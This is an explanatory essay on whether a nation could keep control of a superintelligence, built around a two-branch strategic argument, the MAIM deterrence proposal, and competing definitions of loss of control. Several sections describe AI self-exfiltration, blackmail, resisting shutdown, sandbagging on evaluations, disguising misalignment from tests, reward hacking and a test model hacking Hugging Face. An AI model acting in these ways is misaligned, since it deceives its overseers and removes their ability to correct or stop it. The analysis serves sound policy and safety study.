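# Whether a Nation Can Keep Control of Superintelligence, and Why Losing Control Would Threaten Every State

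## The argument that superintelligence endangers other states either way

Superintelligence means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, though several companies say they intend to. Since about 2024, a small national security literature has developed on how other states should view one state building it first. One answer is that they should be alarmed whether or not that state can control the system. If it can, it can use the system to dominate them. Otherwise, the system may destroy every state, including the one that built it.

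Call the state that first has superintelligence the builder, whether its government did the work or a company on its territory did. The argument then runs:

1. A state builds superintelligence.
2. The builder either keeps control of the system or loses control of it.
3. If the builder keeps control, the survival of its rivals depends on its will.
4. If the builder loses control, the survival of every state is at risk, the builder's included.
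5. So other states have reason to stop the project, and they have that reason without knowing which outcome awaits.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gave the argument this two-way form. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI company Scale AI. The Center's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* states the argument most plainly but less strongly, saying that a builder that keeps control "could undermine the security of its rivals". The paper refers to "a direct threat to the survival of its peers". Step 5 needs the stronger wording, or something close to it, because many things, such as a new class of submarine, undermine a rival's security without giving it reason to contemplate sabotage.

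The argument's main attraction is that people need to agree on little to accept it. Steps 3 and 4 together let a government accept it without deciding whether anyone could control a superintelligence, which is probably the most bitterly disputed question in the field. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues) sorts expert opinion into three camps. The "dominance" camp expects the first owner of superintelligence to keep it under control and overpower everyone else. The "extinction" camp expects humanity to lose control of it and die out, or at least lose its power for good. These two camps largely agree about how fast and how far AI will advance, and differ mainly over whether anyone will find a reliable way to control a superintelligence by the time it exists. A foreign ministry advised by either camp could reach step 5. The "replacement" camp rejects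 the argument because its members expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the relations between states, so they don't think the system would be powerful enough to make step 3 or step 4 true.

Whether step 2 covers every case depends on what counts as control, even though the step looks like a truism. Step 3 does not require malice, because a well-meaning builder would still decide whether its rivals survive, and states have rarely been content to leave that decision to somebody else. The "reason" in step 5 can be outweighed by a stronger one, such as not wanting to attack a country with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues think it will often prevail, and they base on it a proposed form of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance.

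### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. A single AGI system could, for example, draft a treaty, debug an operating system and design a drug trial as well as the leading experts in each field. A superintelligence would far surpass those experts. It might work out in a week how to track submarines that every navy has failed to find for decades. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that the gap between a superintelligence and us could be as wide as the gap between us and frogs or field mice.

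The usual account of how AGI would lead to superintelligence is an automated AI research loop, in which AI systems design the next generation of AI systems without human researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues call this an "intelligence recursion", as distinct from the present practice of people doing AI research with AI's help. In their example, one AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace is copied 10,000 times, which in theory provides the labour of a million researchers who never sleep. Their warning assumes only a tenfold overall speed-up, which would still fit a decade of AI development into a year. This much lower figure leaves a lot of room for bottlenecks, such as a shortage of chips on which to run the experiments.

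An intelligence explosion is the very fast growth in AI capability that such a loop might produce if each round comes quickly and the gains don't soon level off. A country would have experienced one if, within a year, its AI systems went from being about as good as its best scientists to being beyond any scientist's understanding. The loop could also start and then fizzle without causing an explosion. Rendall and colleagues take the explosion seriously, but they name David Thorstad's paper "Against the singularity hypothesis" as one of the strongest cases against it. They also grant the sceptics' point that a brilliant idea must still get through procurement and production before it changes anything in the economy.

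A strategic monopoly is an advantage so large that one state can impose its will on all others, including nuclear powers. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish it from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could, for example, wreck an enemy's power grid with a cyberweapon but would still have to fear the enemy's missiles. A missile defence that could stop every retaliatory strike would be an example of a strategic monopoly, because it would remove the one threat that protects a weaker nuclear state from a stronger one. Superintelligence matters here as a means of producing weapons like these quickly, so step 3 rests on a claim about how fast a clever system could turn ideas into working hardware.

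The term "security dilemma" comes from the study of international relations, and describes a situation in which one state's efforts to make itself safer make others less safe, so that they respond in kind. Missile defence is the standard example. A shield sounds purely defensive, but a state with a good enough one could strike first and survive the retaliation. During the Cold War both superpowers came to see that such shields could upset the balance that deterred them from attacking, and they limited them by treaty in 1972. A superintelligence project poses a similar problem, because its builder may want it as insurance against someone else getting there first, but everyone else sees a rival trying to get there before them.

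### AI in late 2026

No superintelligence exists, and Rendall and colleagues describe it as still only a theoretical possibility. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* adds that experts share no technical threshold that would mark its arrival. AI does, however, perform a growing share of AI research under human direction. The American developer Anthropic says it hands more and more of its development work to AI agents, though no AI has yet developed its own successor without people. The pace may be picking up. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, spent three months embedded inside Anthropic, and Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites its conclusions as evidence that AI is already speeding up AI progress a great deal. *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, a post by the commentator Woodhouse, reports second-hand that Anthropic acknowledges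 it could be advancing at twice its 2024–2025 pace. Forecasts vary widely. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 2,778 experts gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports on experts who now say superintelligence may arrive as soon as 2027. Earlier in 2026, Patel, a podcaster, would have guessed that it was at least most of a decade away. He now expects it by 2030 and finds 2027 plausible, but he means AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, which is closer to AGI as defined above. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and complains that some people now treat a possibility as the baseline. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, is sceptical that self-improving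 AI will take off at all.

### Where the argument came from

The idea that the outcome depends on the machine's obedience is older than the field's interest in states. The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked on Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War, wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that once people had a machine good enough to design a better machine, an "explosion" would clearly follow, leading either to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race. He thought the result would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

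*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966, usually dated to 1965) opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Its famous passage calls this machine the last invention that man need ever make, but writers on AI often omit the proviso that the machine must be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Good therefore distinguished between keeping and losing control from the start, but he considered whether humanity would gain or perish, not what would happen between rival governments.

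Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, brought governments into the argument with his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Rendall and colleagues cite it for the claims that the first state or other group to reach superintelligence might be able to take over the world, and that a superintelligence could harm people merely as a by-product of pursuing its goals, for instance by using up resources they need. These claims are early versions of steps 3 and 4, published a decade before anyone based defence policy on them.

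In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay series arguing that the United States had to stay ahead of China in the race to superintelligence. He wrote that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't." He also took the danger of losing control seriously, and saw it as another reason to lead. He thought a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to make its systems safe, while a country in a close race could not. Rendall and colleagues object that he seemed to assume the United States could reach superintelligence without China launching a preventive war first, and could then either frighten Beijing into accepting an American safety regime or disarm it with tolerable losses.

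Five months later the idea had official backing. Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report on what trade with China means for American security. The Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), sent on 19 November, made 32 recommendations and marked ten as the most important. The first was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The Commission named two specific measures. The executive branch should get broad authority to sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the funding for them. The secretary of defense should give items in the AI supply chain a "DX Rating" so that the project receives national priority. Neither measure addresses how to keep the resulting system under control.

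All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report. The journalist Garrison Lovely wrote on the day of release, in *An influential congressional commission is calling for a militarized race*, that the proposal rested on "threadbare evidence". The Commission asked for AGI but defined it as AI that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which goes well past the usual meaning of AGI and most of the way to superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues read the proposal as a plan to build superintelligence for the sake of a strategic monopoly, and a reader in Beijing might understandably do the same.

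Katzke and Futerman (2024) replied within weeks. *The Manhattan Trap* argues from the racers' own assumptions. People who want to race assume that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, large enough to defeat even a nuclear power, and that governments understand this. If so, China understands it too and has every reason to intervene before an American project is finished. A system able to overpower a superpower's armed forces could presumably also overpower those of the country that built it, if that country lost control. The paper takes no position on how likely loss of control is. It does argue that the military advantage would be decisive only if capability jumped very fast, since rivals could keep up with slow progress, and Katzke and Futerman expect the risk of losing control to be highest during very fast jumps. They add that even a controlled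 system would give its controllers enough power at home to threaten American democracy. They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers joint restraint to racing but will race if it expects the other to.

This argument is strong because it weakens the case for racing whether or not superintelligence would bring dominance. Aschenbrenner and the Commission's sympathisers can't readily deny step 3, since their case for racing rests on the promise of dominance. If superintelligence would bring no such advantage, rivals have less to fear from a controlled system, but the main military reason for racing disappears too. The argument won't persuade somebody who never believed in the advantage, which Katzke and Futerman openly assume for the sake of argument.

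Most parts of the argument had already been made when Hendrycks and colleagues published in March 2025. Aschenbrenner had asked what the United States should do, and Katzke and Futerman had asked whether racing would serve it. Hendrycks and colleagues instead asked what any state would do as it watched a rival's project advance. To that state, the builder's reasons and skill hardly matter, because a builder that keeps control of its AI is a threat and so is one that loses control. They added the condition that the controlled AI be powerful. In one path in their chart of what might follow an American "Manhattan Project", the United States outpaces China and keeps control but never reaches superintelligence. The balance of power shifts very little, yet Beijing still condemns the attempt as a severe escalation, so a bid for a monopoly can cause a crisis even if it fails.

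The latest version of the argument, from Rendall and colleagues in October 2026, is more cautious and draws more on international relations scholarship. They list three dangers in an AI race. Two are familiar from past arms races: a state may lose the race, and the race may start a war. The third, which is new, is that humanity may lose control of the superintelligence itself. International relations scholars call the relations between states anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above them. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with a controlled superintelligence could end this anarchy by putting itself at the top, but that if the system escaped control, it might take that position instead. They are less sure than Hendrycks and colleagues that rivals would act on these dangers. They think governments that have never seen a superintelligence are likely to dismiss the subject as science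 fiction, which makes preventive war less likely but carelessness more likely. They also think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

### A simple scale

A little arithmetic makes the shape of the argument easier to see. Let *p* be the probability that the builder keeps control. Let *r* be how good a world ruled by the controlled system's owner is for some other state, where 0 is destruction and 1 is as good as owning the system itself. Count loss of control as 0 for everyone. The project is then worth

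*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

to the builder, and

*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p* × *r*

to the other state. Since *r* is never more than 1, the other state never values the project more highly than the builder does, and usually values it a good deal less.

Two governments could oppose the same project for different reasons. One might trust the builder's engineers but not its leaders, and so put *p* at 0.9 and *r* at 0.1. The other might trust the leaders but doubt that the engineers are capable enough, and so put *p* at 0.1 and *r* at 0.9. Both get 0.09. If each rates its present situation, with no superintelligence anywhere, at 0.5, both would rather the project stopped. In this sense, step 5 holds without anyone knowing which outcome will occur, because the product is small if either number is small.

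"Other states" in step 5 is too broad, because the same calculation can favor the project for a close ally. An ally that puts both numbers at 0.9 gets 0.81, and if it also rates the present at 0.5, it would want the project finished. The argument applies most strongly to rivals, but it can also apply to the builder. If *p* is 0.1, the builder's own expected value is 0.1, which is worse than the present if it too rates the present at 0.5.

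The scale leaves out much, including what a rival would lose by using force to stop a project. It also treats the future as a single chance event with two possible outcomes. Later sections use the scale only as an illustration, because nobody has measured *p* or *r*, and a builder and its rival may estimate both very differently.

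## What keeping control and losing control mean

People who say that a nation controls a superintelligence may mean any of four things, and a nation could have some of them without the others. The scale above does not separate them and gives the builder a single probability, *p*, of keeping control.

A nation keeps full control of a superintelligence only if it has obedience, sole possession, lawful direction and durability. Obedience, the most basic of these, means that the system does what its operators intend, and that they can correct or stop it when it doesn't. Sole possession means that nobody else has a working copy. Lawful direction means that the orders come from the people legally entitled to give them, not from a company or a faction in the army. Durability means that the other three conditions will still hold next year, after the next election, and after the system has helped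 design its successor. Most AI researchers use "loss of control" to mean a complete and lasting failure of obedience, in which no human authority anywhere can direct, correct or stop the system.

A government might own the only copy of a system, but the system might ignore the officials whom the law authorizes to command it. The government might lawfully command an obedient system while a foreign intelligence service runs the same system abroad. Or the only copy might work perfectly for a general who no longer answers to the president. Durability can fail only when one of the others fails later, but it is listed separately because no test on a given day can establish it. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly compare controlling the automated AI research loop to keeping a large institution from drifting from its mission, which takes constant work and has no one-off solution.

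Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that even people who write at length about loss of control rarely define control first. They define it as the ability to set goals one could plausibly reach and then reach them reliably. This definition starts from what people want, so a state could command its superintelligence perfectly and still be losing control, for example of its food supply. They also argue that control is relative, since one group can control a situation that another has lost control of. Applied to states, this comes close to step 3 of the argument. A builder that keeps control of a superintelligence may take away its rivals' control of their own future.

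### Four hard cases

If a rival's spies copy an obedient AI system, the builder loses sole possession of it, and probably its hope of a strategic monopoly. A trained AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers set during training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model. But the builder still controls its own copy, which works exactly as before, and the rival controls the stolen one, so nobody has lost control in the researchers' sense.

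Theft of this kind is a serious possibility. Hendrycks and colleagues say that an attacker needs only one undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone to spy on most AI companies. Katzke and Futerman note that even the original Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. They add that extreme security has drawbacks, because it would deter talented staff and concentrate the work where a single attack could destroy it. They also see a dilemma for an American project, since rivals will keep up if their spying works and may attack if it doesn't. A thief might also get the weights without the monitoring tools and experienced staff that kept the original model in check, so the theft could lead to a loss of control in another country.

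The EU's code for general-purpose AI, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), uses the term "(self-)exfiltration" both for an intruder stealing a model's weights and for a model copying itself out. This makes sense for a security engineer, who needs the same safeguards against both. For other states the two are very different, because they can bargain with a thief or deter him, while a system that has copied itself out may be under nobody's control.

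Suppose an obedient system serves only the head of the laboratory that built it. The engineers would report complete success, but the government would have lost lawful direction and, with it, any practical benefit from the other kinds of control. Foreign governments would be dealing with a superintelligence controlled by the head of a laboratory rather than by the government with which they have diplomatic relations.

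In a less dramatic case, officials always follow a system's advice because they cannot check it. They formally keep every power they had. Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. These officials can still intervene, but the system does the sensing and deciding for them. Whether they have kept control depends on whether they would notice advice that worked against the country, because nobody can correct a fault they cannot detect. Patients also follow surgeons' advice that they can't check, but they can ask another surgeon, and they find out whether they get better. A government with the world's only superintelligence could not get an equally skilled second opinion, and the results of some decisions would take decades to appear.

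The last case is a system that a government could switch off only by wrecking the economy. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to a power grid, which no country can shut down without immense harm. This need not be a loss of control, since a country that can't do without its grid can still repair and redirect it. But the government has given up its last resort if correction fails. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) recommends that governments reduce the harm of a shutdown in advance by investing in food supplies, medicines and backup power, partly because leaders who expect the harm to be manageable are more likely to order a shutdown.

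### Three routes to losing control

Hendrycks and colleagues describe three ways in which people could lose control of AI: gradual dependence, deliberate release, and an automated research loop that advances faster than its safeguards.

People can lose control of AI by gradually coming to depend on it, even if the machines never rebel. Companies that let AI guide their decisions outpace those that don't, so the others follow. Work then moves too fast for people to keep up without more AI. Systems that began by writing emails come to run whole departments and supply chains, and people lose the skills they would need to take the work back. Armies also come to depend on AI, because a force without it would lose to a force with it. Each step saves time or money, so there is no obvious moment to object, and people end up with little say in how their economy runs.

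Deliberate release requires only one person. Somebody has already told an AI agent called "ChaosGPT" to cause harm, though it achieved nothing. A far more capable system, told to survive and spread, could copy itself to scattered data centres, fund itself by stealing cryptocurrency as North Korea does, and blackmail anyone who tried to stop it. Such a system might be following its instructions faithfully, but nobody could recall it, perhaps not even the person who released it.

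The automated research loop could cause an accidental loss of control. To control the loop, developers must control its first generation of AI researchers, but current safeguards are only partly reliable. Developers also can't learn by trial and error, as engineers usually do, because a full-scale test of the later stages could cause the disaster they are trying to prevent. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that running such a loop at full speed would probably lead to a loss of control.

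Only the loop fits step 4 of the argument well, because it is part of a particular state's bid for superintelligence. Gradual dependence could happen in every advanced economy at about the same time without anyone building a superintelligence, and attacking one rival's data centre would do little to stop it. Deliberate release could happen wherever a copy of the system exists, so theft makes it more likely by adding to the number of people who could release it.

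### How official definitions compare

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "loss of control" only for cases where general-purpose AI is running "outside of anyone's control" and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. It concentrates on active loss, in which the systems themselves undermine oversight, and mostly leaves aside passive loss, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that they no longer govern their own affairs. Active loss would require systems able to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. The tendency could come from a person who orders a system to escape control, out of malice or because they believe AI should be freer.

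The EU's definition is broader in one respect. Its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI describes loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists this among the four risks that providers must always assess under the code. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts developed the code, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act.

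The code's definition of losing control does not require that control be hard to regain. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, whose definition includes "no clear path to regaining control". If a laboratory were unable for one afternoon to shut a model down, it would have lost control in the code's sense but not in the report's.

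Both definitions depend only on whether some human is in control. Neither covers two of the hard cases, in which a thief or a usurper takes control, because thieves and usurpers are human.

| Case | Hendrycks and colleagues | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society gradually comes to depend on AI | Loss of control | Passive loss, mostly left aside | Could fit the wording, but absent from the listed causes |
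| One person releases a dangerous system | Loss of control | Loss, if control is extremely costly or impossible to regain | Loss, if people can't reliably direct, modify or stop it |
| A research loop outruns its safeguards | Loss of control | Loss, on the same condition | Loss; AI that creates or improves AI is a listed cause |
| A rival steals an obedient system | A failure of information security | Not a loss | A security breach |
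| An obedient system serves only the laboratory's head | Not among the three routes | Not a loss | Not a loss; concentration of power appears as a separate risk |

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) comes closest to how Hendrycks and colleagues use "loss of control". Its definition covers people passively giving up control and systems actively undermining it, and it adds that people could cause a loss of control by deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems.

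### Contained, recoverable and permanent losses

A chatbot that gets around one of its restrictions has technically escaped control, as *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out, though no state's survival is at stake. Older writing on AI safety mostly treated loss of control as a threshold, but more recent work treats it as a matter of degree. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, for example, uses warning levels from 0 to 5.

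Stix and colleagues place 12 scenarios from the literature on two axes, severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm). They distinguish three degrees. A "deviation" causes some harm, but too little for the American government to count it as a national-level event, and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is as severe as possible and permanent, and their example is human extinction.

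A contained incident is one that people stop with the means they already have. In a recent example, mentioned in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, a model that OpenAI was testing hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In a recoverable loss, nobody controls the system for a time, and people regain control after terrible harm. In a permanent loss, people never regain control.

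Gruetzemacher bases his whole scheme on the distinction between recoverable and permanent loss of control. In a recoverable case, responders first contain the system by denying it the data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity it depends on. They must then eliminate it before turning anything back on, because a hostile system may have left dormant copies on ordinary devices. For accidents, he would instead use automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading when a stock market crashes, because an accident doesn't adapt to the response as an adversary would. He adds that a permanent loss need not kill everyone and could leave people alive with no say in their future, indefinitely. For an argument about states, this is a better test of permanence than extinction, because no government would consider its state to have survived if a machine ruled it permanently.

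Step 4 is the claim that loss of control puts the survival of every state at risk. A contained incident clearly doesn't, but a recoverable loss might, and trying to stop the system could add to the danger. Gruetzemacher notes that stopping a system that has spread across borders would require either cooperating with other countries or violating their sovereignty, so a country with no AI project of its own could have its networks shut down by foreigners. He also thinks that preparation can make some otherwise permanent losses recoverable, for instance by giving people at power plants physical switches that no software can override. Scoring every loss of control as 0 for everyone, as we did on the scale, is therefore too pessimistic except in the worst cases.

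### Whether there are only two outcomes

In step 2, the builder either keeps control or loses it. This is true by definition if "loses control" means that the builder lacks any of the four kinds of control. But step 4 then becomes very hard to believe, because it implies that every state's survival is at risk whenever the head of a laboratory defies a minister. If "loses control" instead means that no human authority controls the system, step 4 becomes much more plausible, but step 2 omits the cases in which a thief or a usurper controls the system.

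Rewording step 3 closes part of this gap. The revised step would be that other states' survival depends on the will of whoever controls the system, whether or not that is the builder's government. Those states would be no safer at the mercy of a usurper than at the mercy of an elected president.

Shared possession is a real but narrow exception to step 5. If two rivals each have an obedient superintelligence, neither may be able to dominate the other, much as the American nuclear monopoly ended when the Soviet Union got the bomb. A government that trusts its spies to steal a rival's system might therefore want the rival's project to go ahead, since the rival would pay for the development. The exception applies only to states that can both steal the system and run it, and all the others would have two dominant powers to fear instead of one.

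Control can also be partial. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) refers to intermediate kinds of control in which developers must trade safety against control. For example, a system might act on its interpretation of what its operators mean, and so refuse an order that it judges to be a mistake. That would be welcome when the order really was a mistake, but the same system might refuse an order to shut down, which would be alarming. Control might also be contested if a company and a government fought in court over who may command a system while it kept running. Other states would then not know whom to bargain with or deter.

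The argument can survive these complications. Suppose that some other state rates its present situation at 0.5 and sees four possible results of the project. It gives lawful control by the builder a 40% chance and a value of 0.3. Control by a faction, a recoverable loss and a permanent loss each get a 20% chance, with values of 0.1, 0.4 and 0. The project is then worth

0.4 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.22

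to that state, well below 0.5. In fact the probabilities make no difference to the verdict. All four values are below 0.5, so any weighted average of them must be too. A state can accept step 5 without estimating any odds, provided that every outcome it takes seriously is worse for it than the present. The number of outcomes doesn't matter. Once one of them is better than the present, such as a successful theft or rule by a trusted ally, the state has to estimate probabilities after all, and the argument loses the feature that made it attractive.

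A builder may also appear to have kept control when it has not. A misaligned system that understood its situation would have good reason to behave well while people could still correct it. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* already defines deception to include a model detecting that it is being evaluated and deliberately underperforming. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now regularly recognise test prompts as tests.

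A short calculation shows what this does to the builder's evidence. Suppose the builder starts out thinking it equally likely that its system is and isn't under control. A controlled system passes every test. A system that is out of control passes them all with probability *d*, which measures how good it is at disguise. If the system passes everything, the probability that it is under control is

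0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × *d*) = 1 / (1 + *d*).

If *d* is 0.1, this comes to about 0.91, well above the 0.5 the builder began with. If *d* is 0.9, it is only about 0.53, and if *d* is 1, it stays at 0.5 because the tests have provided no evidence. More capable systems are probably better at disguise, so behavioural tests may be least informative about superintelligence, where the answer matters most. A builder could learn more from methods that don't rely on behaviour, such as examining the system's internal workings, if those methods were reliable enough.

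A builder that wrongly believes it is in control will behave like one that is. It may put the system in charge of its weapons and issue demands to its rivals, who then face the dangers of steps 3 and 4 at the same time. It may also sincerely promise to leave them alone, but it can't make promises on behalf of a system it doesn't control. Other states may be unable to tell which outcome they are facing even after it has arrived, which strengthens step 5 in one way. A state could also attack a project that was safely under control, because the builder would have no convincing way to prove that it was.

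### Who controls the system at home

Lawful direction may be the easiest kind of control to overlook, because most writing on the race treats each state as a single actor. Katzke and Futerman argue that even a perfectly obedient superintelligence could end democratic government in the state that builds it. A small group, perhaps one company, one project leader or one part of the national security establishment, would control the system. That group would have the same advantage over the rest of its country that supporters of racing expect the country to have over its rivals, which would make a successful coup far more likely. A race makes this worse, because a project that must be fast and secret leaves little room for public oversight.

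Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expects much the same. In a post quoted by CBS News, he said that successfully controlling such systems would create "the most intense concentration of power in human history". Someone who wants to seize a country today needs thousands of soldiers and officials to cooperate, and many attempts fail because those people refuse. A leader whose obedient AI could do their work would no longer need their consent.

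Constitutions exist to prevent this, but the system could weaken them. Courts and legislatures restrain a president partly because other people would refuse to help him defy them, and the system could replace those people. Aschenbrenner, whose essays made the case for an American lead, hopes that the country can rely on the wisdom of its founders.

A stronger reply, which Katzke and Futerman raise themselves, is to build the system to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, just as we want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. One very capable system that refused to join a coup would then replace the thousands of people who might have refused. If this worked, a superintelligence could make a coup harder than it is today.

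Building a superintelligence to refuse unconstitutional orders conflicts with keeping it obedient. Somebody has to be able to correct the system in case it misreads the constitution, and whoever can do that can also remove the refusal. A country might split this power, so that any change to the system's basic rules needed the consent of the legislature and the courts as well as the executive. This would keep any one leader from removing the refusal alone and still allow correction, though slow correction is dangerous with a fast-moving system. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a race would leave time for this kind of work, and they seem right. With such safeguards, a controlled superintelligence needn't end democracy, but one that a government builds in a hurry and in secret still might.

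This also matters abroad. In the earlier example, a contented ally put *r* at 0.9 because it trusted the builder's leaders. Most of that trust presumably rests on elections, courts and a free press, which the project might weaken. An ally therefore has to ask who will give the orders once the system works, and the builder's current government may not be able to answer.

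## Whether a superintelligence could be kept under control

No superintelligence exists to experiment on, so estimates of *p*, the probability that the builder keeps control, come from reasoning about how AI systems acquire their goals and from experience with much weaker systems. The pessimistic case is roughly that training shapes what a system does but leaves its motives unknown, and that most motives give a capable system some reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown. Pessimists add that the people checking the system would be less capable than it is. An automated AI research loop would also leave them little time to correct mistakes, and they couldn't safely rehearse the loop's last stages.

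On this account, disaster requires both a motive and an opportunity, so developers could avoid it by preventing either one. They would hardly need to watch a system closely if they could reliably give it the goals they intended, and bad goals would matter much less if they could watch it closely enough.

### Goals that nobody chose

AI systems learn much of their behaviour through reinforcement learning. The system attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is only a stand-in for what the developers want. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to collect the same targets over and over and never finished the race.

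Better scoring would have fixed the boat race, but it would not solve the harder problem of giving a system the right goals. Rendall and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning rewards a system for what it does, whatever its reasons, and that many different goals lead to the same behaviour. One assistant might tell the truth because it values honesty and another because it has learned that its graders catch lies, and they would behave alike until the second could lie without being caught. Katzke and Futerman add that even if developers specify exactly the right goals, training may leave the system with an inaccurate version of them.

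Hendrycks and colleagues describe AI systems as "grown" rather than designed, because a developer trains a model for months and then examines it to find out what it can do. They say that models also pick up values that nobody programmed. They report that OpenAI's GPT-4o, left uncorrected, preferred the existence of an OpenAI system to the life of a middle-class American. Penalising such answers may only teach a model to hide its preferences. Developers can also intervene directly on a model's internal workings. Hendrycks and colleagues are pessimistic about the research loop even though they think that careful use of both methods gives "reasonable though imperfect" control over current systems.

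A common reply is that a superintelligence would be clever enough to know what we mean. That seems right, and it answers the worry that a system would follow orders too literally, like the sorcerer's apprentice's broom. But a system that knew what its developers hoped to see would also be the best at showing it to them, whether or not it shared their goals. Some writers also suggest that a superintelligence might adopt the values we would hold if we were impartial and ideally rational. Rendall and colleagues note that philosophers dispute this, and that a system could recognise such values without acting on them.

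Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, objects that the worry depends too much on today's methods. He doesn't think that large language models, the technology behind current chatbots, will lead to human-level intelligence. He favours systems that plan how to meet objectives within limits, with both built in by engineers. If he is right, we can learn little about a superintelligence from the hidden goals of current models. But engineers would still have to write down exactly what they wanted, and people easily get that wrong, as the designers of the boat race did.

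### Why a system might resist correction

More power, more resources and a better chance of survival will usually help a system achieve its goal, whatever that goal is. A system looking for a cancer cure, for example, could do more with more computers, and it couldn't continue if someone switched it off. Such a system could harm people without hating them or being conscious. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with the manager of a hydroelectric project, who floods an anthill without malice towards ants.

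They also reject the idea that we could always switch a superintelligence off. It could copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it on. They cite Lukas Gloor's suggestion that the system might send its own code, with engineering instructions, to governments that have little to lose, and promise to help them dominate the world. The builder's rivals might then help the system escape.

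This part of the argument is weaker than it often sounds. It shows that resisting people would be useful to a system with large, long-term goals, but not that any particular system would resist. A program whose only aim is to finish a translation by noon gains almost nothing from seizing a data centre, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves suggest confining systems to immediate tasks. LeCun has argued that the urge to dominate comes from our evolution as social animals, and that intelligence alone doesn't produce it. He may well be right, but the argument is that a system could seek power as a means to its goals, which doesn't require such an urge.

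A government that wants a strategic monopoly may be unable to use the safer kind of system. Katzke and Futerman expect that a system capable of giving one state a decisive military advantage would have to be a goal-directed agent, because so much of its military value would come from pursuing goals on its own. A system limited to translating text by a set deadline, for example, could not locate another state's submarines.

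Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence on power-seeking by misaligned AI in 2023. Rendall and colleagues report that she thought it hard to be very sure that such power-seeking was a large threat to humanity's existence, and just as hard to be very sure that it was no threat.

### Checking something cleverer than the checker

Hendrycks and colleagues think an AI produced by an intelligence explosion might be as hard for us to contain as an adult would be for a group of three-year-olds. They cite the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who says less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones.

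The comparison with toddlers is unfair because developers can do things to an AI system that toddlers can't do to an adult. Developers build the system, and they can, at least in part, read its thoughts, test how a thousand copies of it respond to temptation, and restrict what it can access. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a similar argument in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They deny that greater intelligence automatically brings greater power, and they propose keeping control through ordinary security engineering, such as monitoring a system, building in fail-safes and giving it no more access than its task requires. They also expect organisations to adopt AI slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous, which would leave time to learn.

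How well this would work on a superintelligence depends on how many of these advantages remain. Tempting a thousand copies is less informative if the copies recognise the test, and Rendall and colleagues note that current systems sometimes change their behaviour when they recognise one. Restricting a system's access also becomes less practical as its job grows. A company can easily deny a customer-service bot access to its payroll, but a system meant to run a national research programme needs access to nearly everything.

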